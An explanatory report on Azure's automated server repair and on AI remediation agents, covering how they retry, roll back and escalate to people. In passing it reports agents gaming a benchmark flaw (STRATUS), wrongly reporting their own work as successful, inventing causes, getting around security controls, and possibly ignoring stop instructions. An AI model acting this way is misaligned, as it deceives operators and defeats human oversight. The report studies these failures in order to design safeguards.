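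Their paper includes a server log that shows why prediction could help. Software had given the server a 70% chance of failing, but nothing acted on the warning. A day and a half later the server crashed, along with 17 virtual machines. The controller tried to contact it, marked it unhealthy, restarted it and waited, but got no response. The controller re-created the virtual machines elsewhere 74 minutes after the crash, a delay almost exactly as long as the three timeouts in 2012. This time the hardware was at fault, and a later diagnosis pointed to the disk.

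At first Microsoft used one plan for every server that it expected to fail. The platform stopped placing new virtual machines on the server and tried to move the existing ones. After seven days it forced out any that remained and sent the server for repair. This plan was often wrong, because some disks were too damaged for the move to work, and some servers were still healthy after seven days, so forcing machines off them interrupted customers unnecessarily.

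Narya can choose from these actions, or from fixed combinations of them:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| No action | The server carries on, as a baseline for comparison |
| Avoid | The platform places new virtual machines there only if it has to |
| Mark unallocatable | The platform places no new virtual machines there |
| Live migration | Virtual machines move to another server while running, with a brief pause |
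| Soft reboot | The server's operating system restarts and the virtual machines keep their memory |
| Service healing | The platform disconnects the virtual machines and restarts them on other servers |
| Human Investigate | The server shuts down and goes to diagnostics |

Levy and colleagues did not trust engineers, including themselves, to guess the best action for each warning sign, so Narya assigns servers with the same warning to different actions at random and counts the interruptions to their virtual machines. When one action is clearly better, Narya uses it for all such servers. A later version uses a "multi-armed bandit", a method that gradually shifts toward the action with the best results but occasionally tries the others in case conditions change.

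One of these tests involved a warning called a Blobcache error. The old plan ended with Human Investigate, which sent the server to diagnostics. Narya tested a plan that returned the server to normal service if it was still running at the end of the waiting period. After Microsoft adopted the new plan, interruptions from this type of failure fell by half. Presumably, many of the servers had recovered, and the old plan had been moving customers off working machines.

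Another experiment tested a soft reboot on servers with a certain disk-controller error. The engineers thought it might help because a few offline tests had gone well, but it failed on all 51 servers where Narya tried it in production.

Narya scores a repair by counting interruptions on both the original server and the servers that receive its virtual machines, so a repair that spreads a fault scores badly. This method would have exposed the problem with service healing on leap day. But Narya normally observes the results for 10 to 30 days before it learns from them, and a cascade that grows every 75 minutes would be over long before then.

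Narya therefore also has rate limits, which Microsoft's engineers can attach to any branch of its decision rules to prevent capacity shortages or cascading failures. Levy and colleagues found these limits useful when outdated rules wrongly flagged many servers in a short time. They added a separate program that monitors for such surges so that engineers can pause the rule. This program is much closer to what Azure needed in 2012, because it treats a surge of "faulty" servers as a possible misdiagnosis.

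### What Narya's percentages mean

Levy and colleagues estimate that in March 2020 Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the old fixed plans. They measure interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year, and count mainly reboots and lost heartbeats. The estimate is based on nine experiments and covers only interruptions caused by the hardware problems that Narya targets. Perfect knowledge of the best action in each case would have increased the reduction to about 35%.

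Narya's precision, the share of flagged servers that really had the suspected fault, was 79.49%. Its recall, the share of actual failures of the relevant types that it had flagged, was 50.7%. At those rates, if Narya flagged 1,000 servers, about 795 of the warnings would be right and 205 wrong, and it would miss about 770 of some 1,570 failures.

A false warning does fairly little harm if Azure only stops placing new virtual machines on the server for a while, but much more if it triggers service healing. This is a good reason to have gentler options than Human Investigate, particularly when one warning in five is false.

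Narya predicted only hardware and firmware failures. Levy and colleagues hoped to predict software failures too, but thought this would be much harder because software changes so often. The leap-day bug would have been especially hard to predict, since no server showed any sign of it before midnight UTC.

### Diagnosing before repairing

Microsoft expanded Narya into Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which began operating in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the system has reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. It still deals mainly with hardware, above all solid-state drives, but also covers some software problems.

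Azure also gives technicians more information. It attaches a fault code with details of the suspected problem before a server goes for repair, and a spare part may already be waiting. If Azure can't move a customer's virtual machine itself, it sends the customer a deadline for moving it.

*Azure Automated Virtual Machine Recovery* (Baranda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate diagnostic stage for failures that have already happened. The platform checks the server, the virtual machine and the hardware components before it chooses a repair. It may restart a specific service for a software problem or move the virtual machine for a hardware problem. It then checks that the virtual machine is fully working before it counts the recovery as complete. The paper reports that average downtime fell by more than half in 18 months, but it doesn't give the starting figure.

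Microsoft promised this separation in 2012. The tests after a repair could also end a cascade early if the platform stopped moving virtual machines when the first few failed. Baranda and colleagues do not say whether it does.

*Kernel Dump based Online Repair* (Shaw, 2025) describes one of the newer diagnostic methods. When a server has trouble, the repair platform takes a snapshot of the operating system's kernel while the server is still running. An analysis service looks for the cause and records it. The platform then picks a repair to match, whereas before it worked through a general list of remedies.

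Shaw gives the example of a hung virtual switch, the software that connects virtual machines to the network. The platform used to move customers' virtual machines away and repair the server aggressively, which restored service but didn't remove the cause. When it has a firm diagnosis, it can instead stop placing new virtual machines on some of the affected servers while specialists examine them.

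The leap-day error was in the guest agent, which runs inside the virtual machine, so a snapshot of the host's kernel would probably have looked normal. A normal snapshot would have been useful evidence against a hardware fault, but it would not have identified the error in the agent.

Diagnosis also helps Azure give up on failing repairs sooner. Shaw writes that when a customer can't stop or delete a virtual machine and every repair fails, the platform can take up to 26 minutes to decide to move the customer's work to another server. The new method is meant to identify the problem within three minutes. Both times are well below the 75 minutes of 2012, but that was a different type of failure, and the three minutes were a target when Shaw wrote.

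### Smaller switches and the order of recovery

On leap day, Microsoft could protect customers only by switching off service management altogether. Narya's "unallocatable" mark instead blocks new virtual machines from a single server without affecting those already on it. Shaw's restricted state does much the same.

Marking every server in a cluster this way would have blocked the new virtual machines that triggered the date error. Narya could not do this, because it limits how many servers one rule can close in a cluster at once. In 2012 Microsoft seemed to have in mind a switch that would let operators block launches across Azure and leave the other functions on, but neither paper describes one.

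Microsoft's promise about shared services was weaker from the start, since it said only that it was "examining our processes." Its later accounts of automatic repair concern individual servers and virtual machines, so they can't show whether Microsoft changed those processes. That would take a timeline of another large outage, showing which services Microsoft restored first.

### How a new setting reaches the servers

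Microsoft now calls its cautious way of releasing changes "safe deployment practices". *Advancing Azure Virtual Machine availability transparency* lists them among the company's methods for preventing outages and says that they use machine learning. Narya belongs to the same family of tools as Gandalf, a service that analyses deployments for safety.

Pandey and colleagues show what this caution meant for one small change in 2018. Their new waiting times were just numbers in a file. But if one of the numbers had been far too low, the Fabric Controller might have rebooted healthy servers in large numbers, so the change went through several steps:

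1. Software calculated new waiting times for each cluster every day.
2. A script put them in a file, and members of two teams reviewed it.
3. The file went out with the regular software release, which took two to three weeks to reach production.
4. Engineers switched on the new times, and the Fabric Controller used them in only 35% of cases.

The experiment applied the setting to only 35% of failures, chosen at random. The rest served as a comparison, and leaving them out also limited the damage a bad value could do.

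This was a routine change, though, and an urgent fix could not wait two weeks. The mistake in the seven clusters came from skipping the stages in an emergency, a situation Pandey and colleagues do not discuss. A careful routine process therefore gives only limited reassurance about what engineers would do during an outage.

### Retry ladders that end with a person

Microsoft also sells automatic repair as part of services that its customers run themselves. Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), its managed version of Kubernetes, uses a sequence much like the one from 2012. If a node reports that it is not ready, or reports nothing, for ten minutes, AKS considers it unhealthy. Microsoft gives these steps for a node that stays unhealthy for at least another five minutes:

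1. AKS reboots the node.
2. If that fails, AKS reimages it, which means that it reinstalls the operating system from a standard image.
3. If that fails too and the node runs Linux, AKS redeploys it.

AKS goes through the sequence up to three times, so it can attempt nine repairs on a Linux node and six on a Windows node. This can take an hour. If the node is still unhealthy, Microsoft advises the customer to investigate it by hand.

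AKS does not try to repair a node that has never registered as healthy. That is almost the leap-day case, and the caution makes sense because a machine that has never worked may well have a defect in its software or settings. AKS also leaves a node alone during an upgrade, when a brief absence is normal. In its instructions, Microsoft limits the attempts on each node but mentions no limit on how many nodes AKS may repair at once.

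Waiting times differ widely between services. For managed clusters on Service Fabric, another Microsoft platform for running applications across many machines, Microsoft set the wait before the first automatic reboot at 24 hours when it introduced the feature. This very cautious wait better suits applications that can run for a day without one of their machines.

Customers who want faster repairs on Service Fabric can install FabricHealer. Microsoft's *FabricHealer 1.1.0.831* describes it as an application that attempts to fix "a set of reliably solvable problems", such as faulty machines and full disks. Its rules for a faulty machine form a ladder:

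- If FabricHealer has not rebooted the machine in the past eight hours, it reboots it.
- If it has, it reinstalls the operating system, unless it has already done that within eight hours too. Some types of cluster do not support this step.
- The next step is to ask Azure to heal the machine, again at most once in eight hours.
- If all of these are used up, FabricHealer logs a message that the machine needs a person and creates a task for manual triage.

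FabricHealer will not schedule any other repair for the machine until someone has fixed the problem and cancelled that task. Calling a person therefore stops automated repair of that machine, whereas in 2012 doing so set off more repairs.

The eight-hour limit would miss a machine that breaks down every nine hours. Each failure would lead only to a reboot, because the previous reboot would be too old to count. The machine could fail about 80 times a month without the ladder escalating it to a person. A second count over a longer period, such as a week, would catch it.

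### AI investigates and a person decides

Microsoft has also started to automate the work that follows an escalation. When a virtual machine takes unusually long to recover, an alert opens a ticket for the engineer on call, who used to search several sets of logs by hand and match up their timestamps. An AI system now does this as soon as the alert fires, according to *AI-Powered Downtime Investigation for Azure VMs* (Baranda, Su and colleagues, 2026).

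The system takes the server's identity and the time of the failure from the ticket, then retrieves the history of both the virtual machine and its host. This shows whether the trouble began in the virtual machine or in the server, a distinction the platform got wrong in 2012. The system then adds the record of attempted repairs, builds a timeline and finds the stage that took longest. It attaches a report with the likely cause to the ticket.

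The investigation takes less than five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 minutes by hand, and total triage time has fallen by half. The system only supplies the report. The engineer cannot chat with it, and "a human always makes the final decision." Baranda and colleagues do not say how often the reports identify the right cause. The error rate matters as much as the speed, because an engineer who opens a ticket at 3:00 AM and finds a finished explanation may be less inclined to look for another one.

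The system relies on rules the team built up over years about what is normal, such as how long each type of recovery should take. These should help most with familiar failures. Each investigation starts from a single virtual machine, so on a day like 29 February 2012 the system might produce hundreds of separate reports within minutes, and someone would still have to notice that they all came from the same fault.

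## When do AI agents that repair systems stop and call a person?

A remediation agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that diagnoses and repairs faults in running systems. Designs from 2025 and 2026 differ in when the agent must stop. Some limit the number of repair attempts, some block repairs that could affect too many machines, and one has the agent weigh each repair against asking a person. Researchers have tested these rules mostly on faults with a single known location, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle a fault that appears on every server at once.

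### How a remediation agent works

A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools. Some tools retrieve logs and measurements, and others restart programs or change settings. The agent then works in a loop:

1. An alert or an engineer starts it.
2. It reads logs, settings and measurements.
3. It forms a diagnosis.
4. It carries out a repair.
5. It checks whether the system has recovered, and if not, it returns to the second step.

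Suppose a shop's payment program crashes because someone changed its database password. The agent finds that the program keeps restarting, opens its log and sees that the database refused the login. It corrects the password, restarts the program and sends a test request. If the request fails, the agent looks for another cause.

Most of an AI repair agent's work is inspecting the system. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 faults in live test systems, agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first changed anything.

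Azure's host agent in 2012 could detect only whether the guest agent had made contact, and its only remedy was a restart. An AI repair agent can read error messages and change its approach between attempts. For example, after one failed restart it could try running the virtual machine on another server.

This freedom also makes the agent harder to predict than a fixed sequence of restarts, because an agent with a command line can do almost anything its permissions allow.

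### Most agents still leave the repair to people

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 published systems that use language models and classified them by what they had done in tests rather than by what their designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate by themselves but not change anything, and two could change a running system. With the other 20, a person has to carry out every repair.

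Neither of the two systems that could make changes had been tested in a controlled comparison in production. One had been evaluated in a user study and the other in simulated environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, similarly finds that, for AI agents in general, the evidence for safeguards such as undoing an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

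Cloud companies already sell agents for this work, including Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that today's research and commercial agents handle one incident at a time. An alert or an engineer starts the agent, and it discards its working notes when the incident ends.

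Such an agent has the same weakness as Azure's automatic investigations of single virtual machines: it keeps no running count of similar failures.

Clark and colleagues also list Devin Oncall, a product whose description includes the phrase "escalates to a human when needed." The phrase doesn't specify how many attempts the agent should make, or how unsure it should be, before it escalates.

### Undo the repair and try another

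*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to repair cloud services without people. It has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a repair. Only the last two may change anything, and they never work at the same time.

STRATUS scores how bad the situation is with a weighted sum:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of service guarantees the system is breaking, and L is the number of unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite.

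STRATUS records the state of the system before each repair, which may take up to 20 commands, and compares the score μ before and after. If μ has not risen, it keeps the repair. Otherwise it undoes every command, starting with the latest. Chen and colleagues call this rule "transactional no-regression."

STRATUS allows a repair to make things worse for a while, as long as it ends well. In one example, moving work off a server raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty version of a program raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, returning the score to 15. This rule depends on being able to undo every action, so STRATUS rejects irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

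After a failed repair STRATUS may retry up to nine times with a different plan. Chen and colleagues tested the value of this on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using the language model GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing failed repairs | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries after undoing failed repairs | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

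Retrying alone solved just one more problem. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair tends to leave the system worse off, which makes the next repair harder. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the increase from three solved to nine is large.

The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of a flaw in the test. Restarting the affected program removed the artificial fault, because the software that injected it no longer recognised the program. Restarting may not work against lasting faults, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and it did not clear the leap-day error.

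They also prove that the score, measured between repairs, never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. It also assumes that the system does not change while the agents are only reading, which is false when a fault is still spreading.

Suppose the score is the number of unhealthy servers, and it starts at 10. The agent correctly repairs two of them, but five healthy servers fail in the meantime. The score has risen to 13, so STRATUS undoes the repair, leaving 15 unhealthy servers. The rule only compares the scores before and after, so it can't separate the effect of the repair from everything else that happened in between.

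STRATUS stops successfully when the original alert has cleared, users' requests work and all the components are healthy. The main text of the paper describes no handover to a person if STRATUS runs out of retries. This fits the aim of working without people, but at that point an operator would most need a message that the agent has stopped without fixing the problem, with a list of what it tried.

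### Three attempts at a plan

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a design that limits an AI agent before it begins a repair. A microreboot restarts only the smallest part of a system that has failed. In this design, the agent cannot issue commands directly and must build a plan from seven permitted actions, such as restarting a service, diverting its traffic, adding capacity or going back to an earlier setting.

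A small conventional program then checks the plan. It rejects actions that fall outside the affected part of the system, conflict with another repair or can't be undone. Each rejection comes with a specific reason, which the planning agent can use to revise the plan. The agent gets up to three attempts. If a plan passes, a second agent reviews it and can still reject it.

Azure's host agent also allowed three attempts, but it counted virtual machines that failed to start. Bindschaedler's limit counts rejected plans, so a plan that passes the checks and then fails does not count toward it. A plan to restart one virtual machine on leap day would probably have passed the checks every time, since a restart is small, permitted and easy to repeat.

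The design also requires an operator to authorise any irreversible action. The system alerts operators if it cannot undo a failed repair, and it flags a repair for human review when the group of services that might have to restart together is larger than 30. In trace data from the Chinese company Alibaba, 12% of groups reached that limit.

The system works out these groups from records of which services call one another. This is a sensible way to predict which services a restart will disturb, but it would not have linked the leap-day failures, because the failing servers did not depend on one another.

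Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. Agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 27 of 30 live tests. Agents limited to the seven actions caused no harm in 30 tests, and none in 50 when the reviewing agent was added. The true rate behind that last result could still be as high as 7%. In a harsher simulation, harm fell from 77% of incidents to 24% with the limited actions, and to 4% when the reviewer was also added.

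In 90 repeated tests, the planning agent turned every rejected plan into an acceptable one within its three attempts, so it never had to give up.

The safeguards also take time. The three agents in this design take about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and review. Kubernetes restarts many failed services in about ten seconds without AI, and for those services the agents more than doubled the recovery time.

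### Abort conditions in a working network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), by Malik of Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes agents that already repair the network of a major cloud provider. One agent decides whether the system can handle that kind of incident. A second writes a plan that defines success and the conditions for aborting. A third carries out the plan, and a fourth checks the result, watches for a relapse and reverses the repair if necessary.

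Writing down the abort conditions before a repair starts makes it harder for an agent to explain away a bad sign, which it can easily do if it decides halfway through whether the repair is going well.

The system hands an incident to a person in any of these cases:

- One of the agents does not respond in time.
- The repair could affect more devices or services than a set limit allows.
- The agents have too little confidence in their diagnosis or plan.
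- The incident looks very different from earlier ones.

The system also tracks its own failures. If too many repairs fail in one category of incident, it loses some of its authority there and may need approval again. If the failure rate rises sharply across all categories, the whole system can switch to an advisory mode, in which it suggests repairs and people carry them out.

This last rule could catch a shared-cause fault, because it counts failed repairs across the whole network and reacts when repairs stop working. Its speed would depend on how soon the checking agent detects a failure. If that took 75 minutes, as it did on leap day, the system could start many more useless repairs before the first failure was detected.

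In a companion paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), Malik reports that the network has more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without people, in about five minutes each, compared with an earlier average of 10.2 hours. They caused no incident in the two most serious classes.

These are the operator's own figures, from a before-and-after comparison, and Malik does not give the number of qualified incidents. One agent first screens out incidents the system cannot handle and passes them straight to people, so these presumably do not count against the 96.6%. The agents handled 12 categories of incident at first and 47 after six months, and Malik recommends starting with frequent, simple problems. New kinds of failure still go to engineers, as do many that involve both the network and the computers attached to it.

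### Act, wait or ask

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats calling a person as one of the agent's normal choices. At each step, the agent can carry out one of 12 repairs, wait for more evidence, do nothing or escalate.

The system first assesses the risk of every repair by estimating how far its effects could spread, how easily it could be reversed, and how uncertain its predicted outcome is. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of working, but the restart scores 0.70 for spread and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

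If any of the three risks is above its limit, the system discards the repair, however promising it is. It ranks the remaining repairs mainly by how well similar ones worked in the past, and carries out the best one only if doing so seems more useful than asking a person.

In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The standard instructions called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system scored the difficulty of reversing a restart at 0.59, above the limit of 0.55, so it rejected the restart. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

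Dai and colleagues ran their tests on Train Ticket, a sample booking application made of 41 services. They collected 8,320 decisions from 1,664 incidents, used 70% for training and 15% for tuning, and kept the rest for the final test. A "runbook" in the table is a fixed list of one repair for each type of fault.

| Method | Incidents resolved | Failed or harmful repairs | Decisions sent to a person |
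|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| The same system with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |

The full system had the fewest bad repairs and resolved the most incidents, although that count includes incidents a person resolved after an escalation. The version with a fixed threshold escalated more decisions to people and still did slightly worse. When Dai and colleagues adjusted both versions to escalate about 34.5% of decisions, the gap widened, with 11.4% bad repairs for the full system and 14.1% for the fixed threshold.

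The paper's formulas imply that the rate of bad repairs is a share of all decisions, including those in which the system repaired nothing. If so, the full system carried out repairs in at most 63.5% of decisions, and at least 17.6% of those repairs (11.2 ÷ 63.5) went wrong, close to the runbook's 18.3%. Most of the improvement over the runbook would then come from attempting fewer repairs rather than choosing better ones. This may still be worthwhile, but it takes up the time of the people who handle more than a third of the decisions.

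An operator can set a target rate for bad repairs, but the system does not always meet it. With a target of 10%, the actual rate was 11.2%. With a target of 5%, it was 7.8%, and escalations rose to 48.2%. Dai and colleagues say their method offers no formal guarantee.

These experiments did not test a fault like the leap-day bug. Each artificial fault affected one service and had a known cause. Each repair ran in a separate copy of the application, which the researchers reset afterwards, so one repair could not set off the next failure. The decisions used for training came from a simulated operator that acted at random a quarter of the time.

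The system escalates less when the engineers on call are busy, which could be harmful in an outage with a shared cause. It sent 27.8% of decisions to people when the engineers' workload was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 2.8% when it was 0.8. This protects engineers from trivial questions on a busy day. But a shared-cause fault would itself make engineers busy, so the system would make most decisions alone just when somebody needed to see the failures together.

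The uncertainty check might not help either. The system compares five predictions of what a repair will do, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. The leap-day symptom, a server on which nothing would start, was familiar, so five predictors trained on ordinary failures could well have made the same wrong prediction.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of wrong diagnoses by replacing the true cause with a random one. When they replaced 30% of the causes, the rate of bad repairs rose to 15.1%, still below the runbook's normal rate. But random mistakes differ from one another, and on leap day every host agent made the same mistake.

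### Benchmarks with a shared cause

The SREGym benchmark includes faults in which several components fail together from a single cause. To solve these, an agent has to connect the symptoms and find that cause. Clark and colleagues do not report a separate score for these faults, so their results do not show how well agents handle them.

They do report scores for 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lacked, such as hardware faults and overloads that persist after the trigger has gone. The table gives the share of problems in which the agent both found the cause and repaired the fault, with no unrelated disturbances present. Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

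| Agent and model | Problems from older benchmarks | New kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

Stronger models released since these tests would probably score higher. The drop from left to right matters more than the scores, because it suggests that success on simple faults is a poor predictor of success on complicated ones.

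In one of the new problems, a failing disk returned occasional read errors. Three agents missed the disk fault in all nine of their runs. They attributed the problem to the application's poor error handling or to users overloading it, and none suggested checking the disk. Azure's host agent made the opposite mistake in 2012, when it treated a software fault as a hardware fault.

The agents also tended to settle on the first plausible problem they found. The earlier example of the changed database password comes from an SREGym problem in which agents often attributed the crash to a lack of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password several times as a possible cause but still chose memory.

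Records of past incidents can make this worse. Li and colleagues gave Claude Code a growing collection of its own earlier cases and let it choose which to read. It solved 31.8% of incidents, compared with 62.7% without any records. Once an old case looked relevant, the agent kept pursuing that explanation even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. When given short repair guides, paired with programs that check when each guide might apply, it solved 65.4%.

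In SREGym, agents that misidentified the cause of a fault still fixed it in 22 to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. That may be good enough for a fault in one place, but if a thousand servers have the same fault, an agent that gets one working without knowing why has not learned how to protect the rest.

SREGym scores an agent on its diagnosis and its repair, so an agent that recognised a problem as beyond its abilities and handed it to a person would fail the test, just like one that made a confident mistake.

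### Agents that stop too early

An agent can also stop because it wrongly judges its work complete. Li and colleagues had an agent install and run 11 applications from their source code. When the agent judged its own work, it reported success every time, but only four applications worked. Some of the others were missing a database or several services. When a second agent judged the work independently, all 11 worked, but the average time rose from 46 to 107 minutes.

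Their repair agent similarly keeps working until none of the system's health checks reports a problem. A different agent wrote the basic checks, so the repair agent cannot claim success by lowering the standard. This defines success clearly, but it doesn't settle when an agent that makes no progress should give up.

An independent judge also has to check the right things. A second review of the package for the seven clusters would not have helped if it had also failed to check the network.

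Several of these designs divide the work among a team of agents, which can make each agent take less responsibility for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams were less likely than single agents to fix harm after discovering it. Whether the agents tested their work, discovered the harm and fixed it accounted for about 84% of the safety gap between the two.

Making one agent the safety lead brought the team's behaviour back to that of a single agent. A written safety document improved safety modestly by making the agents more cautious, but it did not restore single-agent behaviour. Using both was the most reliable remedy. The experiment did not involve repairing cloud systems, but it gives designers a reason to make one agent responsible for deciding when the whole team should stop and call a person.

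## Which parts of the 2012 design would help a repair agent, and which would mislead it?

The cap on attempts and the cluster-wide limit would help an AI repair agent, as long as software outside the agent does the counting. The rule that blamed hardware after three failures would mislead it, and so would the rule that started further repairs when a server was escalated to people. Calling a person worked well for finding the leap-day bug but badly for repairing the seven clusters. Researchers do not seem to have tested these rules on agents facing a fault that every server shares, so most of these judgments are inferred from the 2012 record and narrower studies.

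### What counts as another attempt

In 2012, the limit of three attempts made each host agent stop after 75 minutes instead of continuing to restart a machine that restarting could not fix. AI agents need a limit too. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 projects that use language-model agents and confirmed 68 endless loops in 47 of them. None of the loops had a firm limit. One program, for example, kept asking a model for a plan until the model produced one the program could read.

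The host agent could easily count its attempts because they were identical. An AI agent might restart a virtual machine, reinstall its operating system, change a network setting and then try another server. Common loop checks would count these as four different actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such check, which computes a code from the tool name and inputs of each call and breaks the loop if the same code keeps coming up. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetition only when an agent calls the same tool with the same inputs on at least three turns in a row. Even by this narrow definition, one model repeated itself in 28.9% of its runs and another in 12.4%.

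In tests of small language models, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that telling an agent not to repeat itself made no clear difference. Using software to block calls that had already failed cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% of failed actions. Larger models may follow the instruction better, but blocking does not depend on the model following it.

A better rule is to count every failure to solve a problem, whichever repair the agent tried. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes stopping an agent and calling a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that raised the alarm. On leap day that signal was a new virtual machine's failure to make contact, so the four different repairs would count as four failures.

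The "object" needs a careful definition, though. Azure counted failures by server, so when the platform moved a virtual machine that had failed three times, the count restarted at zero. If the count had followed the virtual machine, its first failure on the second server would have counted as its fourth.

The agent also needs a time limit, because it could spend an hour reading logs between attempts. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore sets separate budgets for attempts, time and cost.

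### What each attempt leaves behind

The host agent reset the virtual machine to a fresh operating system before each retry, so a failed attempt left little behind. An AI agent's failed attempt may leave changed settings or a half-installed program, so its next attempt starts from a different state. Something similar happened in the seven clusters, where some servers were corrupted after several software changes in one night. Repair also seems to be risky work for agents. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a study of coding agents confirmed 547 safety failures, more than 65% of which happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up software.

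STRATUS undoes each failed repair, which works if only one agent is making changes. Suppose instead that two agents edit the same settings file. The first agent's repair fails, so it restores the copy it saved at the start, and this erases the second agent's successful repair.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier, which every system the task changes would record with the change. A controlling program could then reverse one task's changes without disturbing other tasks' changes. If a system keeps no earlier versions, the program would take a compensating action instead. The paper leaves open when to undo a failed task and when to let the agent clean up after itself.

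### What three failures should lead to

Three failures on one server are a good reason to stop retrying, but they don't show that the hardware is at fault. An AI agent that followed the 2012 rule would also blame the hardware, and could add a convincing explanation. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. In another benchmark, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases.

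Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent keep competing explanations open and record the evidence for and against each. They consider it correct for the agent to hand the problem to a person if the evidence cannot distinguish between the explanations. On leap day, a repair agent following this advice would have reported that three clean starts had failed, that the host agent was working and that the cause was unknown. Those findings would not have justified emptying the server.

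Asking several agents for a second opinion helps less than it seems to, because they can all make the same mistake. Malik requires several runs of a model to agree before a critical decision. If three runs each have a 10% chance of being wrong (an invented figure) and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. If they use the same model and read the same misleading log, all three could be wrong in close to one case in ten.

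*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fleets of coding agents. A bad update to their shared model affects all of them, and adding more agents does not average out the harm. Brooker (2016) similarly points out in *Why Must Systems Be Operated?* that mirroring data on two disks protects against independent failures but not against one event that hits both.

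### Stopping repairs when a person is called

The 2012 rule that a handover starts service healing should apply only with direct evidence of a hardware fault, such as a disk error. Without that evidence, the platform could move one virtual machine and wait for it to start before moving the others.

AI agents make this rule more dangerous because they can keep trying new repairs after people arrive. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, predicts an incident in which agents make a difficult fault worse before anyone joins them. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents changed, perhaps while the agents are still changing things. The post draws partly on OpenAI's account of how its agents got around security controls at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.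 That account shows at least that agents can pursue a goal by means nobody expected.

A handover should therefore withdraw the agents' permission to change the affected machines until a person restores it. An instruction to stop would be weaker, since an agent might ignore or work around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that shutting down a controlling agent should also shut down the agents it started, and that each agent should have a time limit in case it loses contact with its controller.

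The person also needs a record of what has happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent explain what it achieved and why it could not finish, suggest what to do next, and save its state. For a repair agent, the most important thing to record is probably which of its changes are still in force. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* argues that any team of responders, human or AI, must work continuously to maintain a shared understanding of the damage, the possible causes and the repairs under way.

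### One count for all the agents

The HI threshold is the most useful part of the 2012 design for AI agents because it stopped the cascade even though every individual diagnosis was wrong, which limits on each agent cannot do.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, shows why with a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and their company limited total exposure to $250,000 a day. A price alert then made buying sensible for all of them at once. Every order stayed within its agent's limit, but the group exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. With 1,000 agents, exposure reached 48 times the limit. A shared account that reserved money for the likely loss before each order kept every run within the limit.

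The result depends on estimating each loss correctly. When the price alert also made losses harder to recover, the shared account failed in 59% of runs.

Mohammadi also tested an emergency stop that reacted to losses already incurred. With instant information, exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit, but with a delay of 50 time steps it reached 2.2 times. The HI threshold also reacted late, because each failure took 75 minutes to register. A shared count for repair agents should therefore include repairs whose results are still unknown. For example, if the limit were ten re-created machines awaiting confirmation, an eleventh would have to wait.

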